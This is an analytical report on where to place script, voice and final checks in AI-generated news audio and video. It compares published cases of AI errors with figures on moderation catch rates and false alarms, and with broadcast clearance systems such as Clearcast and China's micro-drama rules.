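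Before the launch, the Post had people rate scripts as publishable or not. Tani (2025), in *'Iterate through'*, cites a summary of the tests in which between 68% and 84% of scripts failed in each of three rounds. These percentages aren't error rates, because the testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt and could presumably fail one for its tone as well as its facts. Tani also doesn't make clear whether the vetting model had already approved the scripts the testers saw.

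Even so, the results were bad enough to justify a check. In the worked example on inspection, reviewing scripts was worthwhile if more than one in 80 contained an error. Even if only a tenth of the Post's failures were as costly as the errors in that example, the rate of such errors would be more than five times that threshold.

The Post launched the podcasts anyway. Its internal review had concluded that further small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team recommended going ahead, working through the remaining problems with the newsroom and labelling the tool as unfinished. The tests measured the quality of the scripts but were not a checkpoint, because a bad result didn't stop the launch.

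*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that within 48 hours of the launch, staff had found podcasts that invented or misattributed quotations, or presented a source's opinion as the Post's position. These are all script errors, and the vetting model missed them, if it was working as Kattleman described. A program could have caught the invented quotations by searching the article for the exact words in quotation marks. Detecting added commentary is harder because someone has to judge whether the script goes further than the article.

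No newsroom could have an editor listen to a different episode for every subscriber. But if the Post uses one script per article for many listeners, an editor could approve each script once, before the system joins the scripts into episodes. The number of checks would then depend on the number of articles instead of the number of listeners. This would save little work if the system writes a new script for every listener or every choice of host. An editor would also need to check a sample of the joined episodes, since two accurate items can seem connected when one directly follows the other.

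The Post left the last check to its listeners. Chappell notes that the app tells them to verify information against the source material. But the Post made the podcasts partly for people on the move, who can't easily compare a briefing with several articles. The paper did not withdraw the podcasts, and according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, it planned to keep publishing them as a test version.

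### A filter that wasn't running

A much older case involved abusive content and no factual claim to check. "Nothing, Forever" was an endless animated parody of the sitcom "Seinfeld" that began streaming on Twitch in December 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the dialogue, and the show voiced and animated it continuously, so nobody could read each line before it aired.

In early February 2023, the show's main character performed a stand-up routine in which he called being transgender a mental illness. Twitch suspended the stream for at least 14 days. Gizmodo (2023) reports that the makers, Mismatch Media, had been using Davinci, the most capable version of GPT-3. When Davinci began to malfunction, they switched to Curie, a weaker version, and the offensive routine followed.

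The makers first said, in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but not with Curie. They later said they had "mistakenly" believed the moderation system was in place. The Decoder reports that co-creator Skyler Hartle similarly said they had wrongly assumed they were using it correctly.

If the first explanation is right, changing the model disabled a working filter. If the later one is right, the filter may never have worked, and for several weeks Davinci produced nothing bad enough to reveal this. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a guardrail, because a filter with nothing to block looks the same from outside as one that is switched off.

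The error arose in the dialogue, so the earliest place to catch it was between the language model and the voice. Mismatch could have tested the filter there in seconds by sending it a sentence it should block, before the launch and before each change of model. Mismatch had reason to hurry because it wanted to keep the show running. But a backup model is most likely to be needed when people are already dealing with something else, so the backup and its filter need testing in advance.

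### What a minute of review would cost

Mirage made about 100 segments, few enough for people to read the scripts. Daily News Now, a network of AI-generated podcasts, publishes far more. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, counted at least 433 shows and more than 350,000 episodes in about a month, or roughly 11,000 episodes a day.

Its founder, Corey Cambridge, told Indicator that the system makes short audio summaries of publicly available reporting. In one case, at 2:57 p.m., Duke University's student newspaper published an article about a pole vaulter, and 17 minutes later the network's Durham show released an episode about her. The episode repeated almost all the article's facts, often in the same order, along with several of its phrases. Indicator found almost 30 more Durham episodes that seemed to borrow heavily from the same newspaper. It also found similar reuse of stories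 from television stations and technology sites.

Reviewing each of the 11,000 daily episodes for one minute would take about 183 hours a day. At $30 an hour, that would cost $5,500 a day, or about $2 million a year. The network would need around 32 full-time reviewers.

A minute wouldn't be enough to read most scripts either. The Daily News Now!'s *New York City News Today* is billed as a two-minute briefing, which is about 300 words at a normal speaking rate. If the other shows are about as long, the costs would be as follows.

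| Check | Hours a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| One minute on every episode | 183 | $5,500 |
| Reading every script in full | 231 | $6,900 |
| Listening to every episode once | 367 | $11,000 |
| One minute on a random 1% of episodes | 1.8 | $55 |

The total is large, but the price per episode is 50 cents, the same as the script review in the worked example. That review paid for itself if an escaped error cost more than $6.25. The number of episodes doesn't change this threshold, although the kind of episode might. A mistake in a two-minute podcast with few listeners may cost its publisher less than $6.25, because most of the harm falls on the person it misdescribes or the newspaper whose work it copies. Indicator couldn't verify the network's claim of millions of monthly listeners, so outsiders can't tell how many people a typical error reaches.

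Fifty cents is also a lot compared with what such episodes cost to make. Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week* describes another network, Inception Point AI, which had four content staff and apparently spent $1 per episode. A minute of review would raise that cost by half. But four people working 40 hours a week have 3.2 minutes for each of the 3,000 weekly episodes, so Inception Point could in principle look at everything it publishes if its staff did little else, while Daily News Now would need far more people to do the same.

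A hurried human reviewer might not catch the copying anyway. The script reads as a clear, accurate-sounding report about a pole vaulter, and the reviewer would need the original article to recognise it as a copy. A program can do this comparison better. The system must already have the source text when it writes the script, so before the voice stage it could measure how many phrases the two share and hold back any episode above a limit, at very little cost.

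Random samples would serve mainly as a warning, as they do in factories. If 1% of episodes had a particular fault, a daily sample of 110 would include at least one faulty episode on about two days in three.

Whether any check would have stopped the copying depends on what the company intended. Cambridge called Indicator's examples errors that made up a tiny fraction of the output. If that is right, the copying was misalignment, and a comparison program would have helped. Bill Adair, a journalism professor at Duke, regards the repackaging itself as plagiarism. If the product normally works by close reuse, the publisher has no reason to install a check that rejects it.

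### When editors had already reviewed the text

Between November 2022 and January 2023, the technology site CNET used an AI tool to help write 77 explanatory articles, mostly about personal finance. It published errors in them despite human review. The articles had no voice or video, so the case applies only to the script stage.

According to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*, editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo said that CNET's editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts before publishing them. The Desk's *CNET rolls back AI-created articles over errors* reports that the site had also assured readers that the articles went through strict editorial review.

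The website Futurism then found basic mistakes in several of the articles. One said that $10,000 in an account paying 3% a year would earn $10,300. That is the balance at the end of the year, and the interest is only $300. A checker that looked for wrong arithmetic might have passed it, for the same reason that the figure of 50,000 stayed in the repeatedly translated story about a lorry. Another article calculated the interest on a car loan as if the borrower never repaid any of the loan.

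After the complaint, the team responsible for the articles audited all 77. CNET corrected 41 of them, or 53%, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Guglielmo said only a small number needed substantial correction. The rest had smaller faults, such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague wording. In some articles CNET also replaced phrases that were not entirely original.

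The 53% figure is the share of articles that CNET still had to correct after editors had reviewed them. It doesn't show what share of faults the editors missed, because nobody has published how many they fixed beforehand, which may have been hundreds.

The tool produced about six articles a week, around 1% of what CNET published in that period, so overwork is not an obvious explanation for the missed inaccuracies, although the editors no doubt had other work. The Desk questioned whether they were reviewing the articles at all. CNET told Vice that inaccuracies had got through the editing process because "humans make mistakes, too".

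Editors may also have been doing a different job from the one readers imagined. Expanding and polishing a draft draws attention to structure and wording, and the interest calculation was clearly written, so someone had to work out the sum to catch the error. The audit suggests that the same team could find many of the faults once it looked for them.

A video publisher therefore can't estimate a catch rate just from knowing that an editor reviews every script. It also needs to know what the editor compares each script with and for how long.

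### Faults from the later stages

Few of the disclosed errors began after the script. The clearest were in the Post's podcasts, where staff reported mispronunciations alongside more serious script errors. Chappell adds that critics questioned whether the podcast could correctly pronounce the names of the Post's own journalists. These errors were introduced at the voice stage, and the paper was unusually well placed to prevent them because it could have recorded each journalist saying their own name.

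Mirage also had trouble with its voices, although the words were mostly right. Viewers complained most consistently about the flat delivery, which gave every sentence the same weight and put pauses in the wrong places. The company had spent months improving the faces. Its automated checks covered the timing of speech, but someone would have had to listen to a whole segment to notice how dull it was.

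Some audio was much worse. A writer for Indicator listened to 19 of Inception Point's episodes and heard passages such as "Time-end multiples take. To wit see out." Either the script model wrote nonsense or the voice model garbled a sensible script. A listener can't tell which, but the company could find out by comparing a transcript of the recording with the script. An automated grammar test could have stopped a nonsensical script before the voice stage, while the transcript comparison was the earliest useful check for a voice error.

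Pictures can also be wrong before they enter a pipeline. In January 2026, the American news channel MS NOW showed an AI-enhanced photograph of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. The photograph made him look more attractive and ran on air and online without any disclosure that it had been altered, according to the OECD's *MS NOW Admits to Airing AI-Enhanced Image of Alex Pretti* (2026). This happened in a newsroom run by people, but an automated pipeline that collects photographs from the internet could do the same. Reading the script would not have revealed the alteration, because the script could be entirely correct. The earliest check was to trace the photograph to its original before anyone used it.

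### The cases by stage of origin

The table lists each error by the stage where it most likely began. Where the accounts leave the stage uncertain, the first column gives the alternatives.

| Stage of origin | Programme | What reached the audience | Earliest check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, possibly compositing | Mirage News Network | A protester captioned as the US president | Viewing each clip beside its line in the shot list |
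| Script, probably | Mirage News Network | An astronomer given someone else's name | Comparing the script with the newswire report |
| Script, or the analysis before it | Amazon's "Fallout" recap | Flashbacks placed in the 1950s and an offer presented as a threat | Having someone who knows the series read the narration |
| Script | *Washington Post* podcasts | Invented or misattributed quotations and added commentary | Comparing each script with its article |
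| Script | "Nothing, Forever" | Abuse of transgender people | Testing the text filter before changing models |
| Script | Daily News Now | Close copies of other outlets' stories | Measuring shared phrases before the voice stage |
| Script | CNET (text only) | Wrong explanations of interest | Redoing the calculations in the draft |
| Script or voice | Inception Point AI | Garbled sentences | Testing the script's grammar, then comparing it with a transcript |
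| Voice | *Washington Post* podcasts | Mispronunciations | Checking the recording against a pronunciation list |
| Avatar | No case found | | |
| Footage | MS NOW (a human newsroom) | An AI-altered photograph | Tracing the photograph to its original |
| Compositing | No confirmed case | | |

Most of the listed errors are in the script, but this doesn't mean that most errors in AI programmes are. The list includes only errors that somebody noticed, reported and found interesting enough to publish.

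People notice some errors far more easily than others. Suppose a pipeline airs 100 wrong figures and ten captions under the wrong face. If viewers report 2% of the figures and half of the captions, the list of reported incidents will contain two figures and five captions. Anyone who relied on that list would put the checkpoint after compositing, even though the pipeline aired ten times as many wrong figures as misplaced captions.

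The bias can also make script errors seem more common, because journalists can put an invented quotation or a false date in a headline, whereas a slightly mistimed caption is hard to describe and may look like a minor technical fault. Journalists are also probably more likely to report an error by Amazon or *The Washington Post* than the same error on one of 433 local podcasts.

The organisations that collect incidents inherit these biases from their sources. The OECD's monitor gathers its entries automatically from news coverage, and its summary of the MS NOW case was written by AI. In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) keeps a list of AI mistakes in journalism for the trade publication Press Gazette, selecting the main known cases and asking readers to send in others. Such lists are useful for learning what can go wrong. Tobitt's includes a quotation in *The New York Times* that was really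 an AI summary of a Canadian politician's views, much like the false quotations in the Post's podcasts.

Counting entries creates further problems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 462* covers "Nothing, Forever" as one incident with five reports, so an analyst who counted reports would get five times as many failures as one who counted incidents. The stream had been producing dialogue for weeks, and neither count includes any other lines that broke Twitch's rules without anyone complaining.

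Most importantly, incident reports rarely give the number of programmes that had no errors. One reported error among eleven thousand podcasts a day would be almost no evidence of accuracy unless someone had checked them all. Even for Mirage, where the number of segments is known, the two errors reported in more than 100 segments are only a minimum count.

The two useful percentages in these cases came from publishers checking their own work. CNET reviewed all 77 articles, including those nobody had complained about, and the Post had people rate its scripts before launch. Both checks covered only text. To get a comparable figure for finished video, a publisher would have to check a random sample of its programmes against their sources, record the stage where each error began and publish the number of programmes in which it found no errors.

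## Where generators and platforms place their moderation

Companies that sell video generators and platforms that host the results moderate millions of items a year, checking them against their own rules. They look for abuse, fraud and other forbidden content, so their figures are much more informative about misalignment than about factual errors. But a few have published how much their checks catch at different stages, which no newsroom appears to have done.

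### Before generation, before release and after publication

A company can moderate the request or script before generating anything, the output before releasing it, or the published video after a person reports it or a program flags it. OpenAI did all three for its video app, Sora. According to *Creating with Sora safely*, the company checked prompts, then the frames and audio transcripts of the output, and then everything in the app's public feed. Human reviewers focused on the most serious harms.

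Checking the request is cheap because the company hasn't yet paid to generate anything, and the user can reword a rejected request at once. But the check can't catch what the model adds later. For example, the request "a woman outside a hospital" is harmless, but the model might draw someone who looks exactly like Ailsa Buccleuch.

A check on the output covers the pictures and words the audience would get, but the company pays to generate even the videos it rejects, and the customer has to wait for them. The check can also miss things that the checker's version of the video leaves out. For example, a transcript doesn't record that the voice sounded amused while reading out a fraud charge.

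Moderation after publication can use information that didn't exist earlier, such as a complaint from a woman who never agreed to appear in a video, but by then people have watched it.

Live generation leaves no gap between making a video and showing it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how the video company Runway plans to moderate live video. Runway checks the user's input, then sends frames to a fast classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) while the user watches, and stops the stream if the classifier finds a problem. This takes less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content, but borderline requests sometimes led to prohibited content appearing briefly before the stream stopped.

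Runway also checks the complete video before anyone can download or share it, because a frame that looks fine alone may be a problem in context. Context matters even more for speech, since a presenter says little more than one word in half a second and a sentence may become false only at its last word.

### One test of two positions

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) contains something close to the missing placement experiment, although it covers only still images and forbidden content. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that broke its rules, and generated the images. A grading model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether the image broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of the rule-breaking images its prompt check and its image check would each have stopped.

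It did this for both the model's standard mode and its "thinking" mode, which can search the web and reason about the request before generating an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
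| Missed by both | 27 images | 58 images |

The image check, which comes later, caught more than the prompt check in both modes. Adding the image check to the prompt check raised the catch rate by 19 percentage points in standard mode and 40 in thinking mode, while adding the prompt check to the image check raised it by 9 and 11 points.

The two checks' misses were also surprisingly close to independent. If they had been fully independent, about 20 bad images would have passed both checks in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode. The actual numbers were 27 and 58. Earlier sections described models that missed many of the same problems when they examined the same material. Here one check had only the words and the other could also examine the finished picture, which may be why the second check added so much.

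Thinking mode had a lower catch rate, but in both modes slightly under 0.9% of all generated images were bad and got past both checks. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so it produced fewer bad images, and the remaining ones were probably harder to spot. Similarly, if a publisher improves its script model, its editor could catch a smaller share of errors without more of them reaching the audience.

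OpenAI gives no false-alarm rates for either check in this test, so the results can't show which catches more harmful content relative to the false alarms it raises. The prompt check also gets no credit for stopping a harmful request that happened to produce a harmless picture. And if the grading model and the image check miss the same kinds of image, the image check will seem better than it is.

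The results also don't mean that a publisher should check only finished videos. Voice and avatar models mostly leave the words unchanged, so a script check covers much more of the final content than an image prompt check does, at least for what the presenter says.

### Published rates for video

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports the newest catch and false-alarm rates found for a video generator. Sora 2's filters covered prompts, video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. The product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, according to a notice added to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

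To test the filters, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model built to comply with requests. It then measured how much unsafe output they blocked and how much harmless output they blocked by mistake.

| Category | Unsafe output blocked | Harmless output blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Sexual content using someone's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
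| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |
| Other adult sexual content | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |

The self-harm filter caught the most and also had the most false alarms, as expected from a filter set to be strict. A filter like this might block legitimate bulletins on a site that reports on inquests.

Even a 3% false-alarm rate can produce more wrong rejections than right ones when violations are rare. Suppose a service makes 10,000 videos, of which 100 break the rule on violence. At Sora's rates, the filter would correctly block 95 of them and wrongly block 297 harmless ones, so three-quarters of the blocked videos would be fine. (Ordinary videos may cause fewer false alarms than OpenAI's test material, which might have been closer to the line.)

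Other companies publish less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions "advanced production filters" but gives no rates for them. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* explains that the Veo model checks prompts against categories such as violence and sexual content. A publisher choosing between these products would have to run its own test to compare how well their filters work.

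### What avatar and voice companies check

Synthesia, which turns scripts into presenter videos, puts its main check at the script. Voica (2026) writes in *Why we're partnering with Cinder* that the company assesses every script before generating any video, and warns users while they write if a script might break its rules. Voica is Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, so this is the company's own account.

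At Synthesia, a program first assesses videos and passes some to human moderators. The moderators consider the purpose and context of the whole video and the type of avatar, according to Diaz-Gomes in *Understanding Synthesia's Manual Review Process*. Synthesia is now adding an automated agent from the moderation company Cinder to review every decision by the first program and refer only real judgement calls to a person.

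Human moderators were already reviewing less. They handled 792,586 items in 2024, about 12% as many as the automated system, and between 3% and 4% as many in 2025. (Voica gives two totals for 2025, 382,792 and 441,086.) Human review can also be slow. Synthesia's *Content moderation* has separate advice for customers who have waited more than 24 hours, by which time a daily bulletin would be out of date.

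HeyGen, a competitor, commits to less. Its *Content Moderation Policy* (2024) doesn't promise a check on every script. Under the policy, HeyGen "may" use automated tools to flag content, and human moderators may review anything. HeyGen can prevent a video from being generated or remove it later. If the automatic review rejects a video, the customer can ask for a manual one (HeyGen, *Why is my video pending or rejected*).

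ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, says in *Safety* that it uses classifiers, human reviewers and investigators for monitoring. It acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes miss abuse and sometimes block legitimate users. Under its *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, even an unsuccessful attempt to break the rules is a violation.

The value of a second check depends on who has the final say. In OpenAI's image test, either check could block an image. In a test that Synthesia commissioned in 2024, two outside experts spent a month trying to make harmful videos, and one with misinformation about COVID-19 got through. Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024) reports that the automated system had flagged the video, but a human moderator approved it by mistake.

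Suppose a program catches 90% of bad videos, an editor catches 80%, and their mistakes are independent. If either can block a video, together they catch 98%. If the editor reviews only what the program flags and can release it, they catch 72%. But if each wrongly rejects 5% of good videos, the first arrangement rejects almost 10% of them and the second only 0.25%. A site might let either block a crime report, but let the editor overrule the program on a weather clip.

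### Checking consent to use a face or voice

The company checks for consent when someone creates an avatar or a voice, not each time they make a video.

To create an avatar from a photograph on Synthesia, the person has to record a consent video. Synthesia's *Photo avatars content moderation* lists reasons for rejecting it, such as a recording that cuts off too soon, a second person speaking, or signs that the person is confused or under pressure. HeyGen requires explicit consent from the person shown, and its *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* describes using biometric data to confirm a user's identity during avatar creation. Cloning a celebrity's voice also requires HeyGen's written approval, but the company warns in its moderation policy that the checks don't establish that every voice is authorised.

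ElevenLabs blocks users from cloning celebrity and other high-risk voices. For its more advanced clones, which need at least 30 minutes of audio, the user must pass a test called Voice Captcha that confirms the uploaded voice is theirs, according to ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*. Its instant clones need only one to five minutes of audio.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six companies didn't take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that these four, including ElevenLabs, let testers clone a colleague's voice from existing audio after they ticked a box or made a similar declaration. The testers presumably used ElevenLabs' instant clones, and the company may have changed its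 controls since.

Synthesia did well in another outside test, though the only account cited here is the company's own. Voica reports that the Belgian broadcaster RTBF tried to make deepfakes, political propaganda, racist content and investment scams with several video tools. Synthesia blocked all four, while several competitors produced them all.

A stricter design blocks generation until the speaker consents aloud. In Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent*, the system writes a new sentence of about 20 words that gives consent and names the voice model. A speech recogniser checks that the person has read it aloud, and the recording can then serve as the sample for the clone. Because the sentence is new each time, a recording of an old interview won't pass the check, but a clone made with another tool might.

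A news site needs a presenter's consent to use a clone of their voice. Even with consent, the cloned voice can still announce something false, such as forty bed closures that never happened, so the site also needs to check each script.

### Why removal figures are not catch rates

Synthesia's automated system removed 841,957 items in 2025, up from 314,403 in 2024. The number of items it reviewed grew by 77%, and the share it removed rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The higher share could mean that the system got better at finding violations, that more users broke the rules, that the rules became stricter, or that the system made more false alarms. Calculating the system's catch rate would require the total number of violations, including those it missed.

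The same problem affects platforms' figures. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* preserves an old example. Google originally reported that YouTube had removed 228 million comments in the first three months of 2019, and that automated flagging had been first to detect 99.3% of them. (It later revised the figures because it had recorded some removals incorrectly.)

The 99.3% figure is a share of the comments that YouTube removed, so it doesn't measure what proportion of all abusive comments the software caught. If the software had missed another billion abusive comments and nobody had reported them, the figure would be the same. If users had stopped reporting comments altogether, it would have risen to 100%.

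Platforms also report how many videos they removed before anyone watched them. This is a useful measure of speed, since those videos harmed no viewers, but it too leaves out the videos that stayed up. A platform could remove every video it finds within seconds and still miss half of the bad ones.

Estimating a catch rate requires checking a random sample of what the system allowed. Suppose a service correctly removes 100 of 10,000 videos. Reviewers then check 1,000 of the remaining 9,900 and find five violations, which suggests that the 9,900 contain about 50. The catch rate is then around 100 out of 150, or 67%. This estimate is rough because the sample contains only five violations, but it is far more informative than a count of removals.

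Appeals give limited information about false alarms. Synthesia handled 12,450 appeals in 2025 and reversed about 31% of the decisions. If all the appeals were about removals, these reversals amounted to 0.4% of everything it removed. The true share of wrong removals is probably above 0.4%, because many users don't appeal and only paying customers can, and below 31%, because those who do appeal are more likely to have a good case.

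Independent reviewers reverse platforms' decisions more often, though this may partly be because platforms often fail to respond to them. Appeals Centre Europe, which rules on disputes between users and social media companies, overturned Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that these reversals included cases that users won by default because the platform never sent the content.

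### When each part passes but the whole should not

In 2020, researchers at Facebook built Hateful Memes, a dataset that tests for combination errors. It contains 10,000 pictures with text, many of which are hateful only because of the pairing. For some of these, the researchers made a harmless version by changing just the picture or just the words, so that a program couldn't succeed by recognising suspicious words. People classified about 85% of the memes correctly, and the best program at the time classified about 65% correctly.

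Separate checks, however good, can't catch errors like the wrong face in the fraud story. Suppose the bulletin uses two captions, "Tom Reid, charged with fraud" and "Ailsa Buccleuch, health board chair", and one photograph of each person. Two of the four possible pairings are correct. Each caption and each photograph appears in one correct pairing and one wrong one, so a checker that receives only a caption or only a photograph can't tell whether the pairing is correct.

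Adding up the results of two separate checks doesn't help either. Suppose one program gives each caption a risk score, another does the same for each photograph, and the site rejects any pair whose combined score is above a limit. The two correct pairs contain the same four items as the two wrong pairs, so both sets have the same total score. If both wrong pairs are above the limit, at least one correct pair must be too, and the site will reject it as well. To reject only the wrong pairs, the site needs a check that examines the caption and photograph together.

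Generator companies have begun to analyse an uploaded picture and its instruction together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a new step that does this to detect malicious edits. A photograph of Buccleuch and the instruction "add handcuffs" are each harmless, but together they would produce a fake picture of an arrest.

It isn't clear how much this helped. In OpenAI's adversarial test, unsafe images reached the user in 1.09% of cases with the new Sunburst model and 1.41% with the new Flare model, compared with 1.64% with Images 2.0. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI had changed the models as well as the checks.

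Even with the complete video, a moderation model may recognise that handcuffs and a name suggest an arrest but not be able to identify the person shown. If it also had an approved photograph of Tom Reid, it would still have to judge reliably whether the faces match, and the vision-language models tested earlier often failed at similar tasks.

### What moderation leaves to the editor

A moderator can usually recognise graphic violence or a racial slur without knowing where the video came from, but can't recognise a plausible falsehood that way. "The board will close forty beds" contains nothing that any of these companies forbids in general, so even a filter that caught all abuse would let it through. Even the filter failure on "Nothing, Forever" involved lines that a listener could immediately recognise as abusive.

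Some companies ban misinformation but have trouble enforcing the ban. NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* tested the app with false claims, and the app generated some of the videos but not others, for no clear reason. NewsGuard also tested three voice assistants on prompts based on 20 false claims and concluded that guardrails can block known falsehoods in audio. That approach relies on someone having already identified the claim as false, which nobody will have done for a number that a script model has just gotten wrong.

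Moderation can also block accurate news. In its 2024 test, Synthesia refused to generate a factually correct video about current affairs because its rules didn't allow organisations outside the news business to use stock avatars for reporting. HeyGen's policy forbids content "related to political matters", which could include an accurate report on a council election. A site should therefore check a supplier's rules before building a pipeline around its product, and shouldn't treat approval or rejection as evidence of whether a report is accurate.

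The results about placement apply to a news pipeline better than the filters themselves do. As in the worked example on inspection, checking both the text and the finished video is likely to catch more factual errors than checking either alone. The exact percentages won't apply, because OpenAI's tests used prompts from people trying to break the rules, while most errors in a news pipeline are accidental.

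This difference also affects what a checkpoint should report. Synthesia often gives customers only a general reason for a rejection because, as Farley explains in *How does Synthesia moderate content?*, details could help people work around the rules. A newsroom has nobody trying to evade the rules in its own pipeline, so its checker can show the editor exactly what is wrong.

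## Script and final approval in broadcasting, and what the law requires

British television advertisements go through both checks the news site is choosing between. Clearcast, the company that clears them for the main commercial broadcasters, reads the script before filming and watches the finished film before it airs. China's broadcasting regulator has a similar pair of checks for online micro-dramas, serials with very short episodes. Clearcast and the regulator have both had to decide what to check early and what to leave until the end, though neither system handles daily news.

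### How Clearcast clears an advertisement

An advertising agency first sends Clearcast a script, with evidence for any claims in it. According to Clearcast's *Ad clearance process FAQs*, a member of staff reads these and either approves the script or asks for changes. Scientific and technical claims may also go to a consultant. Once Clearcast has approved the script, the agency submits the film for the second stage. Agencies usually submit the script before spending much on production, so they can fix an unsupported claim by rewriting the script instead of reshooting the film.

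The second check covers problems that a script can't show. The rules forbid flashing that could set off seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, and nobody can tell from a script how fast a picture will flash. Reading the script wouldn't have caught the news site's mispronunciation of "Buccleuch" either.

Clearcast's *Service Levels (SLAs) for Clearing Ads* sets a target of three working days for 85% of scripts. The rest are typically more complex. Agencies can pay for a quicker review through Clearcast's *Fast Track*, which applies the same rules to the script, a rough cut or the final film. Clearcast charges £660 plus VAT for all three. Approval of a final film within two hours costs £1,320 plus VAT, and Clearcast guarantees this only if it has already approved the rough cut. This suggests that a late check can be quick when earlier ones have settled most of the questions. A news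 site could work the same way by approving the facts and photographs early, so that the last reviewer only has to look for what the later stages have added.

In 2023, Clearcast reviewed 24,740 scripts and 57,720 videos, or about 2.3 videos per script (Clearcast, *All things ad clearance in 2023*, 2024). An agency may make several versions from one script, and the total may count rough cuts separately, so the ratio doesn't show that most films failed and had to be resubmitted. Clearcast doesn't appear to publish how many films it sent back after approving their scripts, which would show how useful the second check is.

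Clearcast's figures on complaints are less useful. The Advertising Standards Authority, which rules on complaints about British advertising, upheld 19 complaints in 31 published rulings that year. Clearcast calls this an improvement on 2022, when the regulator upheld 22 in 39, but the share upheld rose from 56% to 61%. The regulator also rules only when someone has complained, so its rulings have the same gaps as the lists of AI incidents, and comparing the 19 upheld complaints with the 57,720 videos does not give a reliable error rate.

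Radio advertising moves much faster. Radiocentre, the trade body for commercial radio, handles about 2,500 scripts in a typical month. It approves around 94% of them in less than 24 hours and about 77% in under eight working hours. These figures cover only scripts, so they don't show how often anyone listens to the finished advertisement. But they suggest that a script check can fit into a same-day schedule, even when an outside body does it.

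### Micro-dramas in China

Micro-dramas had about 700 million users in China in 2025, and the market was worth more than 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion), according to Chambers and Partners' *Media & Entertainment 2026* (2026). Varsity's *Tighter Control Over Micro Drama Industry in China* (2025) reports that the national regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, has been tightening its control of them since 2024. In November 2025, the regulator announced a campaign against harmful animated series. The campaign ran until March 2026 and brought AI-generated animated series into the regulator's tiered review system for the first time, according to Panda Shorts (2025), a Chinese state radio website.

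For the early check, producers file a plan for the series before they make it. The late check is a distribution licence, which permits the release of the finished series. *Shanghai to support quality development of AI-powered micro dramas* (Shanghai Municipal Government, May 2026) refers to the planning filings and promises a service centre where companies can get advice on review.

A series' tier determines how much of this process it has to go through. In June 2026, the regulator published draft rules for micro-dramas, the country's first to cover the whole industry, according to Caixin's *China Proposes New Rules for Booming Micro-Drama Industry* (2026). The draft had three categories based on budget and subject, each with its own filing, disclosure and licensing requirements, according to Jiemian's *China proposes tiered regulatory framework for short-form dramas*. Oversight would be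 stricter for expensive productions and for those about topics such as politics, national security, religion, diplomacy, law enforcement or the courts.

The regulation took effect on September 1, 2026. TechNode reports that it covers all micro-dramas with episodes shorter than 20 minutes and assigns responsibilities for production, review and distribution. AI-made dramas must also carry a prominent label in every episode, but the label doesn't exempt them from review.

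Some series have only had to pass a company's own review. Jiemian's *China tightens oversight on micro-drama titles* reports that problems persisted in these series after the regulator introduced an earlier version of the tiers. The problems were worst on small programs inside larger apps, where producers often chose titles to attract traffic. A company that profits from a sensational title has a reason to approve it, and a news site that tells its script model to open with something gripping gives its own reviewer a similar reason to approve a sensational script.

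Sorting productions by subject resembles the earlier suggestion that a site should check every crime report twice and not check weather clips. But a publisher would set the tier by how much an error could harm someone like Tom Reid, while the Chinese list consists largely of subjects that are sensitive for the state.

### Why both systems keep two checks

An early check stops people from spending money on something that can't be shown, but only a late check can cover the pictures, the sound and anything that changed after the first approval. This is probably why both systems have kept both checks.

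A script check saves less money on AI-made video, because rendering a scene again is much cheaper than bringing back a film crew. But the check can be worthwhile even when rework is free, as it was in the worked example on inspection. Clearcast also uses the script stage to compare claims with their evidence, which would be worth doing however cheap filming became.

The most obvious objection is delay. Three working days may suit an advertising campaign, but would hold a bulletin about Monday's health board meeting until Thursday. Another objection is cost, since Clearcast's £660 is a small part of many advertising budgets but would pay for well over a thousand script reviews at the worked example's price of 50 cents.

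Approval systems can also make people too cautious. An agency that expects a refusal may drop a claim it could have proved, and nobody counts the claims that agencies drop. Complaints reveal only the opposite mistake, when a reviewer approves something that should have been stopped. An appeal can correct some wrongful refusals, but it can't help an agency that never submitted the claim. Clearcast lets agencies take a dispute to a meeting of senior staff and then to a committee of broadcasters' representatives, whose decision is final.

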